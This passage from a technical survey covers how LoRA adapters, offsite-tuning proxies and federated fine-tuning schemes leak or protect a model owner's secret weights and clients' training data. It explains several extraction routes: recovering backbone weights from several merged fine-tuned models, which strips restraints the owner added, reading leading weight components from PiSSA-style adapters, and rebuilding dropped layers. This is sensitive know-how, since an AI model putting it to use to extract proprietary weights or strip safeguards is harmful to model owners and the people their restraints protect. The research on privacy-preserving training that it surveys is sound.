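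Adapters reveal more about their training than about the backbone. *W2T* (2026) predicted from an adapter's weights alone how well it would do on a test of school science questions, and recovered information about the images used to train other adapters. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), Tan, Du and Feng planted secrets in training records and found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets. They measured a capacity of 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter for adapters on a small test model. So sending exact adapters to every hospital exposes the new skill and possibly some patient data, even where it exposes almost nothing of the backbone. A dishonest server can also exploit LoRA to recover clients' data, as *MineGrad* (2026) showed by tampering with the model and its adapters.

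### Adapters that start from the backbone's own components

The reassuring part of this picture depends on the random start, and some popular variants of LoRA replace it. PiSSA, the method of Meng and colleagues, builds the initial adapters out of W₀. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

W₀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along v, scales it by σ, and outputs the result along u. The terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest. PiSSA initializes B with the columns √σᵢuᵢ and A with the rows √σᵢvᵢᵀ from the first r terms, so BA starts as the closest rank-r matrix to W₀. Training keeps the initial remainder, W₀ − BA, frozen and changes only B and A.

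If W₀ has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), its singular values are 4 and 2, and the first term of its singular value decomposition is the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). Anyone who receives a rank-1 PiSSA adapter for this layer can compute that matrix by multiplying B by A, and each of its entries is within 1 of the true weight. An adapter usually reveals a smaller share of a real matrix. For example, a GPT-3 attention matrix has up to 12,288 terms, and a rank-4 adapter contains four of them. But PiSSA's experiments used much higher ranks. For Llama 2 7B, the adapters had 320 million parameters, nearly 5% as many as the model itself, and before training all of them were computed from the model's weights.

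The method is attractive because it often trains better than ordinary LoRA. Mistral 7B reached 72.86% on a set of school mathematics problems with PiSSA and 67.7% with LoRA. *FeDeRA* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) starts federated clients' adapters in the same way. With FeDeRA, RoBERTa reached 82.21% on a news classification task after 1,000 rounds, compared with 80.25% for federated LoRA. FedRCA uses up to 64 leading components of each adapted matrix to give clients with adapters of different ranks a common starting point. Chen and colleagues note that clients can compute these components from the pretrained weights or receive them once from the server.

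In all three papers, whoever trains the adapters also has the full model, so the components reveal nothing new to them. But if the company kept the backbone secret and gave the hospitals a degraded substitute with PiSSA-style adapters, its first message would reveal the leading components of every adapted matrix, exact up to ordinary rounding. The attacker would need only that message and the knowledge that the company had initialized the adapters this way. Later training would not protect these components, since a hospital could keep the first message. The hospital would still lack the remaining components, and how useful the leading ones are without them is an open question.

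This is an inference from the formulas, but one of PiSSA's experiments supports the concern. Meng and colleagues stored the frozen remainder at 4 bits and kept the leading components at full precision. The result was closer to the original weights than a version with the whole matrix at 4 bits. This helps people who want to save memory, but it is a problem for a company that wants its proxy to differ from the real model. A company with a secret backbone can avoid the problem by starting the adapters from random numbers and zeros, but it gives up any performance the better start would have gained.

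### Recovering a backbone from several tuned versions

There is one known way to recover original weights almost exactly from models fine-tuned with LoRA. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, consider an owner who merges each adapter into the backbone and releases the sums. The attacker has several full matrices

W′ᵢ = W₀ + BᵢAᵢ

all made from the same W₀, without knowing the separate adapters. A single W′ is no use, because one can split it into a backbone and a low-rank part in endlessly many ways. Several of them together narrow the possibilities, since the same W₀ has to leave a low-rank remainder in every case.

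Their algorithm, Spectral DeTuning, first guesses that W₀ is the average of the W′ᵢ. It subtracts this guess from each W′ᵢ and keeps only the largest r terms of the difference as an estimate of that version's adapter. It then subtracts each estimated adapter from its W′ᵢ, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats. It needs no training data and never runs the model. An attacker who does not know the ranks can find them from the differences between pairs of matrices.

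Horwitz and colleagues recovered the weights from before fine-tuning for an image classifier and the image generator Stable Diffusion, using five tuned versions of each. For Mistral 7B, they used twelve versions after supervised fine-tuning, or eight after a later stage that trains the model on human preferences. With the twelve Mistral versions, the typical squared error per weight was around 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 10⁻⁹ for using one of the tuned models as the estimate. The recovery took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards, and they knew of no defence.

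This attack takes the sum W₀ + BA and removes the adapter BA to recover the backbone weights W₀. A client that has only adapters cannot use it, however many it collects, because none of them contains W₀ as a term. Federated clients who receive the full backbone do not need the attack because they already have W₀.

A company with a secret backbone would be at risk later, if it handed out finished models. Suppose it used LoRA to make separate versions for cardiology, radiology and ten other departments, merged each adapter into the backbone, and let hospitals run the resulting models on their own machines. Besides having twelve working models, the hospitals could probably pool them to recover the original backbone, without any restraints the company had added through those adapters.

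## Offsite-tuning: a proxy made by removing layers

A company that wants to keep its backbone secret has to give the hospitals a substitute to run. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) proposes using the company's own model with some of its blocks removed. In the paper's setting, one company sends the model to one client, and the client sends it back once. Federated versions repeat this exchange with many clients over many rounds.

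### From the company to the hospital and back

The method has six steps:

1. The company divides its model into the first two blocks, the last two blocks and the middle. The first and last blocks are the *trainable end layers*.
2. It removes some of the middle blocks at even intervals. The blocks that remain form the *emulator*.
3. If it can afford to, it distills the emulator so that it behaves more like the complete middle.
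4. It sends the end layers and the emulator to the hospital. Together they are the proxy model.
5. The hospital runs its records through the whole proxy, but trains only the end layers.
6. The hospital returns the end layers, and the company puts them back around the complete middle. The result is the *plug-in model*.

Xiao and colleagues call the end layers the "adapter", although these are full blocks of the model, not small added matrices as in LoRA. In their experiments, training some blocks at each end worked much better than training the same number only at the start or only at the end.

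To choose which middle blocks to keep, the company numbers them from 0 to m − 1 and decides on a number k. It then keeps the blocks numbered

⌊ j × (m − 1) / (k − 1) ⌋ for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. Take a model with 12 blocks. Blocks 1, 2, 11 and 12 are the end layers, which leaves eight in the middle, numbered 0 to 7. To keep four of them, the company steps through the middle in strides of 7/3, or about 2.33. The multiples are 0, 2.33, 4.67 and 7, so it keeps numbers 0, 2, 4 and 7, which are blocks 3, 5, 7 and 10 of the original. The hospital receives blocks 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 11 and 12. The rule always keeps the first and last middle blocks, which Xiao and colleagues found beneficial.

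After this surgery, block 5 receives its input directly from block 3, although it learned to work with the output of block 4. Distillation repairs some of the damage. Let xᵢ be the activations that the first end layers pass on for the i-th piece of text, E(xᵢ) what the complete middle makes of them, and E\*(xᵢ) what the emulator makes of them. The company trains the emulator to minimise

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖E\*(xᵢ) − E(xᵢ)‖²

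over N pieces of public text. Xiao and colleagues used one of the thirty parts of the Pile, a large public collection, and went through it once.

End layers trained around one set of middle layers might not work around another. *CRaSh* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) investigated this by comparing the weights from offsite-tuning with those from fine-tuning the full model. Both sets of weights lay in the same low-loss region, and the loss stayed low along the straight line between them. Both had started from the same pretrained weights, and McMahan and colleagues also needed a shared starting point for averaging to work.

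### Three conditions and the problem they define

Xiao and colleagues require three things of a successful method:

- The plug-in model beats the untuned model. Otherwise there was no point in training.
- The plug-in model beats the tuned proxy. Otherwise the hospital would be happy to keep the proxy and would not need the company.
- The plug-in model comes close to the full model fine-tuned directly on the same data. Otherwise the hospital pays too much for its privacy.

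The first and third conditions require the proxy to give useful gradients, and the second requires it to be a poor model, even after the hospital has trained it. The *proxy-model problem* is to find a proxy that meets both requirements.

The three conditions are loose. The second sets no minimum gap, so a plug-in model meets it by beating the proxy by a tenth of a point. It also does not compare the proxy with the company's original model, which the company was already selling. None of the three concerns the weights, even though without distillation every block in the proxy is an exact copy of a block in the original model.

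The table gives average accuracy in percent over eight question-answering and sentence-completion tests. The proxy for GPT-2 XL keeps 20 of the model's 48 blocks. OPT and BLOOM are families of open models. Their proxies keep 12 of 24 blocks for OPT-1.3B, 22 of 32 for OPT-6.7B and 16 of 30 for BLOOM-7.1B.

| Model | Untuned | Tuned proxy | Plug-in | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, distilled | 41.9 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
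| OPT-1.3B, distilled | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| OPT-6.7B, not distilled | 48.4 | 35.6 | 53.0 | – |
| BLOOM-7.1B, not distilled | 46.0 | 42.0 | 52.1 | – |

Both smaller models meet all three conditions, but their tuned proxies also beat the company's untuned models. With OPT-1.3B, the hospital's tuned proxy scores 4.1 points above the untuned model, compared with 6.5 for the company's tuned model. Over half of the 4.1 points comes from one test, WebQuestions, where the untuned model scores 4.6% and the tuned proxy 24.3%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the tuned proxy still scores below the untuned model, 37.0% to 41.5%, so the hospital gets much of the new skill but less of the general capability.

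The larger models look much better for the company, with gaps of 17 and 10 points. Xiao and colleagues lacked the resources to distill these proxies or fine-tune the full models, so they did not test the third condition at this scale. In their later comparison, Fan and colleagues found that offsite-tuning methods consistently performed worse than ordinary fine-tuning on pooled data.

### Distillation helps the hospital more than the company

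Xiao and colleagues also measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. A model that always split its probability evenly among 15 words, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 15. The gap here is the proxy's perplexity minus the plug-in model's.

| | Tuned proxy | Plug-in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
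| GPT-2 XL, not distilled | 30.48 | 19.69 | 10.79 |
| GPT-2 XL, distilled | 17.64 | 14.94 | 2.70 |
| OPT-1.3B, not distilled | 18.44 | 14.63 | 3.81 |
| OPT-1.3B, distilled | 15.54 | 13.15 | 2.39 |

Untuned GPT-2 XL, the company's original model, has a perplexity of 20.44. Without distillation, the hospital's proxy is far worse than this model, and the company's weights are quite safe, but the company gains almost nothing from the hospital's data. Distillation lowers the plug-in model's perplexity by 4.75, bringing it near the 13.58 of full fine-tuning. It also lowers the proxy's perplexity by 12.84, which makes the proxy a better model of Wikipedia text than the company's original.

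OPT-1.3B shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Distillation improves the plug-in model by 1.48 and the proxy by 2.90. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 2.47, which does not match its table.) Xiao and colleagues conclude that a clear gap remains and that the model's privacy is "still well preserved". A gap does remain, but distillation reduces it to a quarter of its original size for GPT-2 XL.

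In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with two image models, CLIP and EVA, the gap between proxy and plug-in nearly vanished. On six sets of pictures, such as flowers, cars and pets, no proxy scored a full percentage point below its plug-in model. On one set, the CLIP proxy scored 99.11% and the plug-in 99.13%. They suspect that small image models do about as well as large ones on these tests. If so, the gap depends as much on the task as on the proxy, and a hospital that only wants to sort letters by department may well find a degraded model good enough.

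Other ways of compressing the middle did worse on the second condition. When Xiao and colleagues pruned small weights or quantized the middle instead of removing blocks, they found no significant gap between the proxy and the plug-in model. They chose layer-drop because it left a clear gap and gave the best plug-in model. Later work on low-bit proxies quantizes much more aggressively.

### Why useful gradients tend to come from a good model

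The two demands conflict because a proxy that produced the same error as the full model for every word would also make the same predictions, and so would be just as valuable. Training starts from this error, which is computed at the top of the model. For each possible next word, it is the predicted probability minus the right answer (1 for the word that came next and 0 for all others). Suppose there are three possible words, the first is right, and the full model predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The error is −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a proxy can produce exactly that error only if it also predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

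No method can therefore perfectly separate gradient quality from proxy quality, but training doesn't need perfect gradients. The hospital adds up the gradients from many words before each training step, so a proxy's errors can partly cancel in the sum, even though each one spoils a prediction. Any method that partly separates the two qualities has to rely on this tolerance for errors.

The end layers also learn to compensate for the proxy's missing blocks. This helps the hospital but is useless to the company, whose model still has those blocks. One of Xiao and colleagues' results fits this explanation. On GPT-2 XL, they replaced full training of the end layers with LoRA in those layers, which reduced the trainable parameters from 123 million to 410,000. The tuned proxy got worse, from 17.64 to 18.42, while the plug-in model improved slightly, from 14.94 to 14.84. Perhaps the end layers could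 compensate less for the missing blocks with so few trainable parameters. The effect was much weaker on OPT-1.3B, where both models became marginally worse.

### Filling the holes

CRaSh and ScaleOT both start from the observation that some blocks matter more than others, so removing them at even intervals is wasteful.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that neighbouring blocks in large models often produce very similar activations. CRaSh, short for clustering, removing and sharing, repeatedly merges the most similar neighbours into clusters until the desired number remains. It keeps only the central block of each cluster, and the proxy runs that block again in place of each removed one. If blocks 5, 6 and 7 form a cluster around block 6, the proxy runs block 6 three times. This restores the original depth without sending any more weights, and the company does not have to train anything. CRaSh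 also spreads the trainable blocks through the model instead of putting them at the ends.

For OPT-1.3B, CRaSh raised the plug-in model's average over the eight tests to 48.4, from 46.5 with evenly spaced layer-drop. All of the gain came from the repetition, since the clustered version without it averaged 46.2, slightly below layer-drop. Repetition raised the tuned proxy only from 43.2 to 43.6, so it helped the company about five times as much as the hospital. This is among the best evidence that the plug-in model can improve with little change in the tuned proxy, although it comes from a single model.

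ScaleOT, by Yao, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleOT*, fills each hole with a small trained network called a harmonizer. To find out which blocks it can spare, the method gives every block an importance score and repeatedly builds trial models in which harmonizers replace half of the blocks. Blocks with higher scores are more likely to stay. The harmonizers learn by ordinary next-word prediction, and the scores change according to how well each trial model does. If trial model j has loss Lⱼ on held-out text and there are three trial models, its reward is

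rⱼ = e^(−Lⱼ) − (e^(−L₁) + e^(−L₂) + e^(−L₃)) / 3

Trial models with losses of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 get rewards of about 0.032, −0.003 and −0.029. These rewards raise the importance of the blocks kept in the first model and lower that of the blocks kept in the third. A block kept in both gets both adjustments. In the finished proxy, the hospital trains a few of the most important blocks, harmonizers replace the least important quarter, and the rest stay frozen.

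This procedure rewards trial models for being good language models. That should improve the gradients, but it conflicts directly with the requirement that the proxy perform poorly, as the results show. For GPT-2 XL, the plug-in model averaged 50.1, slightly above full fine-tuning at 49.9, while the tuned proxy averaged 48.5. The proxy was therefore 1.6 points behind the plug-in model, a smaller gap than the 2.9 points with distilled layer-drop.

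### Making the proxy worse on purpose

ScaleOT therefore damages the proxy again in a second stage. It replaces each attention matrix in the frozen blocks with a low-rank approximation, keeping only the leading terms of the singular value decomposition, which PiSSA also uses. Yao and colleagues tried the same on the feed-forward matrices, but this hurt the plug-in model as quickly as the proxy. Compressing only the attention matrices hurt the proxy more than the plug-in model.

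On GPT-2 XL, rank compression lowered the tuned proxy's average by 3.5 points and the plug-in model's by only 0.8, widening the gap to 4.3, which is a fairly good trade for the company. The plug-in model lost more on larger models, though the paper describes the loss as minimal. Its average fell by 1.3 points for OPT-6.7B and by about 3 for LLaMA-7B, from 61.2 to 58.2. Since untuned LLaMA-7B scores 49.8, the company lost about a quarter of the gain from the hospital's data. The paper does not list the LLaMA proxy's score without rank compression, so it is hard to tell how much protection the compression added.

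Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, a later paper from much the same team, put the conflict into a formula. Let L be the loss on test data. The company wants a compression method that minimises

[L(plug-in) − L(fully fine-tuned)] − λ [L(tuned proxy) − L(plug-in)]

The first bracket is what the company loses by training on a proxy. The second is the gap, which the company wants to be large, and the number λ sets how much it cares about the gap. (As printed, the paper's opening formula has the second bracket the wrong way round, but the later ones, which the method uses, agree with its stated aim.)

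Nobody can compute this before the hospital has trained, so GradOT uses an approximation. Compressing a matrix changes its weights w by some amount δ. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes when the weights do. For small changes, the gradient shifts by about Hδ, and the loss rises by about g · δ, the sum of the products of matching entries. The score for a proposed change is

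score(δ) = ‖Hδ‖₁ − λ g · δ

where ‖ ‖₁ adds up absolute values. GradOT looks for changes with a low score, meaning those that barely disturb the gradient but raise the loss.

For example, in the one-weight model from the beginning, with w = 2, x = 3 and y = 5, the gradient is 3 and the second derivative is x² = 9. Changing w to either 1.9 or 2.1 shifts the gradient by 0.9, but 1.9 lowers the loss by about 0.3 and 2.1 raises it by about 0.3. With λ = 1, their scores are 1.2 and 0.6, so GradOT would send the hospital 2.1, which makes the model worse while distorting the gradient no more than 1.9 would.

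In the attention matrices, GradOT uses the score to choose which terms of the singular value decomposition to keep, rather than just keeping the largest, though it always keeps the top 5% by size. In the feed-forward module, it uses the score to choose which channels to remove, where a channel is a column of one matrix and the matching row of the next. The proxy has all the original blocks, but they are thinner. It has 60% of the original parameters for OPT-1.3B and 70% for the larger models. Yao and colleagues estimate g and H from 1,500 questions that do not come from the hospital's task. The whole procedure takes about ten minutes for OPT-1.3B, compared with 60 hours for distillation.

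The same approximation gives the score a weakness. When a model is fully trained, g is close to zero, so the second term contributes little and the loss rises mainly through the next term in the expansion, ½ δᵀHδ. But a change that leaves the gradient alone has Hδ near zero, so this term is near zero too. Small changes to a fully trained model that preserve the gradient therefore also preserve its performance. GradOT has some room to preserve the gradient while lowering performance, because a pretrained model is not fully trained for question answering and removing a third of the weights is not a small change. However, the formula is only a rough guide for large changes.

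### Does the separation succeed?

The published averages for OPT-1.3B allow a fairly direct test. The untuned model scores 42.5 and the fully fine-tuned one 49.9.

| How the company makes the proxy | Tuned proxy | Plug-in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even layer-drop | 43.2 | 46.5 | 3.3 |
| Even layer-drop, distilled | 46.6 | 49.0 | 2.4 |
| CRaSh | 43.6 | 48.4 | 4.8 |
| GradOT | 45.0 | 49.8 | 4.8 |
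| ScaleOT with rank compression | 46.2 | 49.9 | 3.7 |
| ScaleOT without rank compression | 47.1 | 50.3 | 3.2 |

The later methods find better compromises. GradOT beats distilled layer-drop on both counts, with a plug-in model 0.8 points better and a proxy 1.6 points worse. But apart from distilled layer-drop, the rows have the same order in both columns, so a company that moves to a better plug-in model also gives clients a better proxy. For GPT-2 XL, the perplexities put all four methods in the same order on both measures. From best to worst, the plug-in models are ScaleOT without rank compression (14.60), distilled layer-drop (14.94), ScaleOT with rank compression (15.95) and plain layer-drop (19.69), and their proxies score 16.62, 17.64, 20.65 and 30.48.

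Every tuned proxy in the table also beats the untuned OPT-1.3B. Plain layer-drop keeps 40% of the middle layers, while GradOT keeps 60% of the parameters, so some of the improvement in GradOT's gradients may come from sending more of the model.

GradOT's experiments give mixed support for its score. Yao and colleagues compared versions with and without it on three of the tests. Using the score to choose terms in the attention matrices left the plug-in average almost unchanged (50.8 instead of 50.9) and lowered the tuned proxy's from 48.2 to 46.3, which is the kind of separation the method is meant to produce. They also varied λ on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. For the attention matrices, the highest setting lowered the proxy's score by 3.2 points compared with λ = 0, and the plug-in model's by 1.4. For the feed-forward matrices, it lowered the proxy's score by 5.0 points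 and the plug-in model's by 6.6, so it damaged the company's model more than the hospital's. The test has only 500 questions, so each of these scores has a standard error of about two points.

The gap is wider for larger models. For LLaMA-7B, it was about 8 points with CRaSh and ScaleOT and 6 with GradOT. The untuned model averaged 49.8. CRaSh's tuned proxy averaged slightly less, at 48.9, ScaleOT's averaged the same, and GradOT's averaged 52.1. Both papers by Yao and colleagues understate plain layer-drop's LLaMA-7B score on SciQ, a science test, reprinting it as 83.5 when Zhang and colleagues reported 93.5. With the correct score, GradOT's lead over plain layer-drop shrinks from 4.1 points to 2.8.

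OPT-6.7B is a less favorable case for the newer methods. Compared with Xiao and colleagues' results, they raised the plug-in model's score only from 53.0 to about 55.5, but the tuned proxy's from 35.6 to between 48 and 50. Better tuning may explain part of the difference, since different teams trained these proxies and Xiao and colleagues' proxy scored barely above guessing on HellaSwag even after training. If so, poor training caused part of the original 17-point gap, and a hospital that trained the proxy more carefully would have closed much of it.

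Research on saving memory supports the idea that adapters trained on a weakened model can improve the original. In *Train Small, Infer Large*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed most of the weights of Llama 2 70B, trained low-rank adapters on what was left, and attached the adapters to the original model. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 52% to 57%, although the model used for training needed only about a thirteenth of the original's storage. Random pruning worked as well on this test as a more careful method.

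The conflict also arose in the same study. At high compression, the pruned model no longer matched the original well enough, so the team trained it further on general text before attaching the adapters. In tests on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, this improved both the adapted full model and the adapted pruned model. The extra training does no harm when the user already has the original, but a company trying to keep its weights secret would be improving the copy it gives away.

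### What the hospital might rebuild

These gaps all apply to the proxy after the hospital has followed the instructions. Xiao and colleagues write in their method section that users will not reach acceptable performance "even with fine-tuning", but they tested fine-tuning only on the end layers. They are more careful at the end of the paper, where they say they have yet to show that the method leaks no information about the model. They also leave to future research whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the emulator and the end layers.

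In *CRaSh*, Zhang and colleagues regard repeating the kept blocks as the most effective way to reconstruct the original model, but argue that it falls short because the tuned proxy does not reach the full model's untuned performance. Their results only partly support this, since the tuned proxy beats the untuned model on three of the eight tests for each of OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B. Repetition is also a weak attack, because it uses only weights the hospital already has and trains no replacements for the missing ones. Further training can repair a model with missing layers. *LaCo* (2024), a paper on compressing models, reports that a pruned Llama 2 7B quickly regained performance after training on about a billion word fragments.

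Sending fewer blocks should make reconstruction harder, and Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-6.7B still improved when the hospital received only 6 of the model's 32 blocks. But they had to send 50–60% of the blocks to match full fine-tuning. GradOT instead gives the hospital part of every block. These parts include the leading terms of each attention matrix and most of the feed-forward channels, with their exact original values if the company sends them unquantized. None of these papers tests whether having these parts makes the missing ones easier to rebuild.

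The hospital also keeps the end layers it trained. *VeilTune* (2026), a paper on protecting low-rank adapters, counts offsite-tuning among the methods in which the tuned part belongs to the data owner by design. With a single hospital, the company loses little, because the new skill came from that hospital's own records. In a federation, the same layers would also contain knowledge learned from the other hospitals' records.

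## Proxy models in federated training: FedSP, FedBiOT and FedProxy

Federated training repeats the offsite-tuning exchange with many hospitals over tens or hundreds of rounds. The server has to average what the hospitals return, then transfer the result to a model that none of them has trained. That model also changes from round to round, so a proxy that approximated it well at the start may approximate it poorly later.

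### How a proxy leads training astray

In the earlier one-weight model, suppose the company's weight is w = 2, the hospital's stand-in is 1.9, x = 3 and y = 5. In every round, the hospital trains the stand-in a little, and the company makes the same change to its own weight. The stand-in stops changing at 1.67, where it predicts 5 and its gradient is zero. By then both weights have fallen by 0.23, so the company's weight is 1.77 and its model predicts 5.3. That is closer to the target than the original 6, but further rounds cannot remove the remaining error because the hospital's gradient stays at zero.

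Peng, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *FedPFT*, worked out how large a proxy's errors may be. Let ∇f be the true gradient and δ the difference between the proxy's gradient and the true one. Training on the proxy still brings the company's model to its best possible loss if, at every step,

‖δ‖² < ½ ‖∇f‖²

and if the errors from all the steps together stay within a second limit. The first condition means that the error must be shorter than about 71% of the true gradient. In the example, the error is always 0.9, while the true gradient shrinks from 3 to 0.9, so the condition holds at first and fails later. The theorem assumes a bowl-shaped (convex) loss, which transformers do not have. Still, it gives a plausible reason why a proxy that is good enough for one round may not be good enough for a hundred.

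Peng and colleagues also object that layer-drop leaves the removed blocks untrained. Their proxy keeps every block but removes the feed-forward units with the smallest weights, so hospitals can train the attention matrices at every depth. In some rounds, the server distills the proxy again to realign it with the full model. It changes only the feed-forward units that are mostly inactive on the hospitals' records, because distillation on unrelated text could otherwise undo what the proxy has learned.

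This realignment helps training at the expense of secrecy. The distillation that Peng and colleagues run before the first round includes the penalty

‖W₁W₂ − W₁′W₂′‖²

where W₁ and W₂ are the two feed-forward matrices of an original block, and W₁′ and W₂′ are their thinned versions. Minimising it should improve the gradients, but it also puts information about the removed weights into the file that the hospitals receive.

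### Exchanging only prompts

FedSP, which Dong, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tunable Soft Prompts are Messengers in Federated Learning*, sends far less of the model. The hospitals and the server exchange *soft prompts*, which are trainable vectors that the program places in front of the text at every block, as if the text began with some extra words. The real words can draw on these vectors through the attention module, so well-chosen vectors steer the model without any change to its weights. FedSP works as follows:

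1. The server copies one block of its model, by default the first, and distills it on the model's final activations.
2. It sends this small proxy to every hospital once. The hospital runs the same block repeatedly, 48 times for GPT-2 XL, with a different soft prompt each time.
3. In each round, the server sends out the current prompts. The hospital first trains the block on its own records while the prompts stay fixed, and then trains the prompts while the block stays fixed.
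4. The hospital returns only the prompts. The server averages them, attaches them to the full model and trains them further.

For GPT-2 XL, a client holds 111 million parameters instead of 1.6 billion, and about 7 million numbers travel each round. On seven question-answering tests, the full model with FedSP's prompts averaged 50.3%, compared with 47.6% for the untuned model. When clients trained soft prompts directly on the full model, the average was 51.0%, and ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model reached 53.2%. Leaving out the initial distillation lowered FedSP's average to 42.2%, below that of the untuned model.

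These results look very good for so small a proxy, but they depend on the server's own training in step 4. Dong and colleagues' description of the method does not name the data for this step, and none of their ablations removes it. Zhu and colleagues did remove it when they compared FedSP with their own FedLPP on four text-generation datasets:

| Version of FedSP | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Complete | 26.42 |
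| Without training at the server | 0.14 |
| Without training at the clients | 29.64 |

In the last row, the server trained the prompts without the clients, on labelled examples drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data, and did better than it did with them. In the middle row, where the server only averaged the clients' prompts, the model produced almost nothing usable. So in this test, the company needed the kind of data that federation is supposed to make unnecessary.

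Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the mismatch between the proxy and the full model, because prompts fitted to the proxy do not carry over. Averaging may add to the problem. Each hospital trains its own copy of the block before it trains the prompts, and these copies never return to the server, so after a few rounds each hospital is fitting prompts to a different model. Zhu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they used different tasks from Dong and colleagues, but poor settings are unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 0.14 and 26.42.

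### Refitting the emulator between rounds

*FedBiOT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps much more of the original model and does not need labelled data at the server. It starts from offsite-tuning but puts all the trainable end layers at the top, as the last two or four blocks. The server makes the emulator by dropping some of the remaining blocks at even intervals. Hospitals train low-rank adapters in the end layers, and between rounds the server trains low-rank adapters in the emulator on public text.

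The two sides have different goals, which Wu and colleagues write as a two-level problem. Let a be the weights of the end layers, aₜ their values at the start of round t, and e the weights of the emulator. Hospital k holds a share pₖ of the data and has loss Fₖ on its own records. The hospitals together minimise

Σₖ pₖ Fₖ(a, e) + (ε/2) ‖a − aₜ‖²

by changing a, while the server chooses e to minimise the average of

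‖E\*(x) − E(x)‖² + λ KL(P(x) ‖ P\*(x))

over public texts x. As before, E(x) is the output of the complete set of blocks below the end layers and E\*(x) is the emulator's. P(x) and P\*(x) are the next-word probabilities that result when the current end layers are on top of each. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, by adding up P ln(P/P\*) over all possible words. If the full model gives three words the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the proxy gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.027. It is zero only when the two agree exactly.

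The activation term, ‖E\*(x) − E(x)‖², trains the emulator to substitute for the missing blocks whatever layers sit on top of it. The output term trains the proxy to match the full model's predictions with the current end layers. Because the trainable layers are all at the top, the company's layers below them do not change and E(x) stays fixed, so only the output term depends on the hospitals' training. The penalty (ε/2)‖a − aₜ‖² keeps the end layers from moving too far in one round, so that the emulator the server has just fitted to them still suits them.

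Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B. They divided the training data for school mathematics problems evenly among three clients. The untuned model solved 13.4% of the test problems. FedOT is the federated version of offsite-tuning.

| | Trained proxy | Full model with the trained layers |
|---|---|---|
| FedOT, 20% of blocks dropped | 2.4% | 10.2% |
| FedBiOT, 20% dropped | 3.4% | 15.2% |
| FedOT, 50% dropped | 1.9% | 7.5% |
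| FedBiOT, 50% dropped | 1.8% | 14.0% |

The FedBiOT rows are for four end layers. FedOT made the company's model worse, so it fails the first of offsite-tuning's conditions. FedBiOT improved the model only slightly. With half the blocks dropped, the model solved 185 of 1,319 problems, up from 177. With two end layers instead of four, it solved only 156. Even after training, the proxies were nearly useless at mathematics, so the hospitals gained very little of this ability.

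In the programming experiments, nine clients each held examples in a different programming language, and two end layers worked better than four. With 20% of the blocks dropped, FedBiOT solved Java problems on the first attempt 12.9% of the time, compared with 6.3% for FedOT. The difference was smaller for Python, where FedBiOT scored 14.9% and FedOT 12.2%.

The server's repeated distillation probably explains part of FedBiOT's lead, but why it helps is unclear. The server takes 500 distillation steps before training and 10 more between rounds, or about 5,000 more over 500 rounds. Wu and colleagues do not compare this with taking all 5,500 steps at the start, so the benefit could come from distilling longer rather than from following the model as it changes.

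The method requires little computation from the hospitals because gradients only travel back through the top few blocks. With two end layers and 20% of blocks dropped, processing a token takes about half as much computation as with FedOT. Communication rises from 4 to 15 MB per round because the server also sends the emulator's adapters, but this is still tiny compared with the full model, which is 28 GB at 32-bit precision.

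### Choosing blocks by their influence

Fan and colleagues argue that the small trainable part is what holds these methods back. In FedProxy, the hospitals train the whole proxy, and every block of it goes back into the company's model. The server therefore has to choose which blocks to send, and it does so with a score called *Block Influence*. If xᵢ is the vector for a word fragment as it enters block i and xᵢ₊₁ is the vector as it leaves, then

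BIᵢ = 1 − average of (xᵢ · xᵢ₊₁) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xᵢ₊₁‖)

The fraction is the cosine between the two vectors, and the average covers all the word fragments in a set of public texts. A block that turns (3, 4) into (4, 3) has a cosine of 24/25 and an influence of 0.04, while one that turns it into (5, 0) has a cosine of 15/25 and an influence of 0.4. The server keeps the blocks with the highest scores and deletes the rest.

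The score comes from *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to make models smaller with as little damage as possible. With 27% of Llama 2 7B removed in this way, and no retraining, the model kept 86% of its average score on 13 tests. Most of the expendable blocks were in the middle and later parts of the models. A company that uses the score to build a proxy therefore gives away the blocks that contribute most and keeps the ones it could most easily do without. General ability still drops steeply when half of the blocks are removed, as the untrained proxy's average of 0.37 shows, but the choice of blocks does not contribute to that drop.

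### Training, merging and overwriting

Each hospital trains low-rank adapters throughout the proxy and returns the result. When the hospitals' data differ a great deal, their changes to a weight can cancel out in an average, so the server computes a conflict score for each weight:

C = 1 − |number of increases − number of decreases| / number of hospitals

If three of four hospitals raised a weight and one lowered it, C is 0.5. If all four raised it, C is 0. In the next round, hospitals are penalized for moving weights with a high C. Fan and colleagues write that the penalty leaves more freedom on conflicting weights, but their formula leaves less. To merge the updates, the server counts a hospital's update more heavily if it resembles the others, trims the outliers' updates, and then averages only the changes in the dominant direction for each weight.

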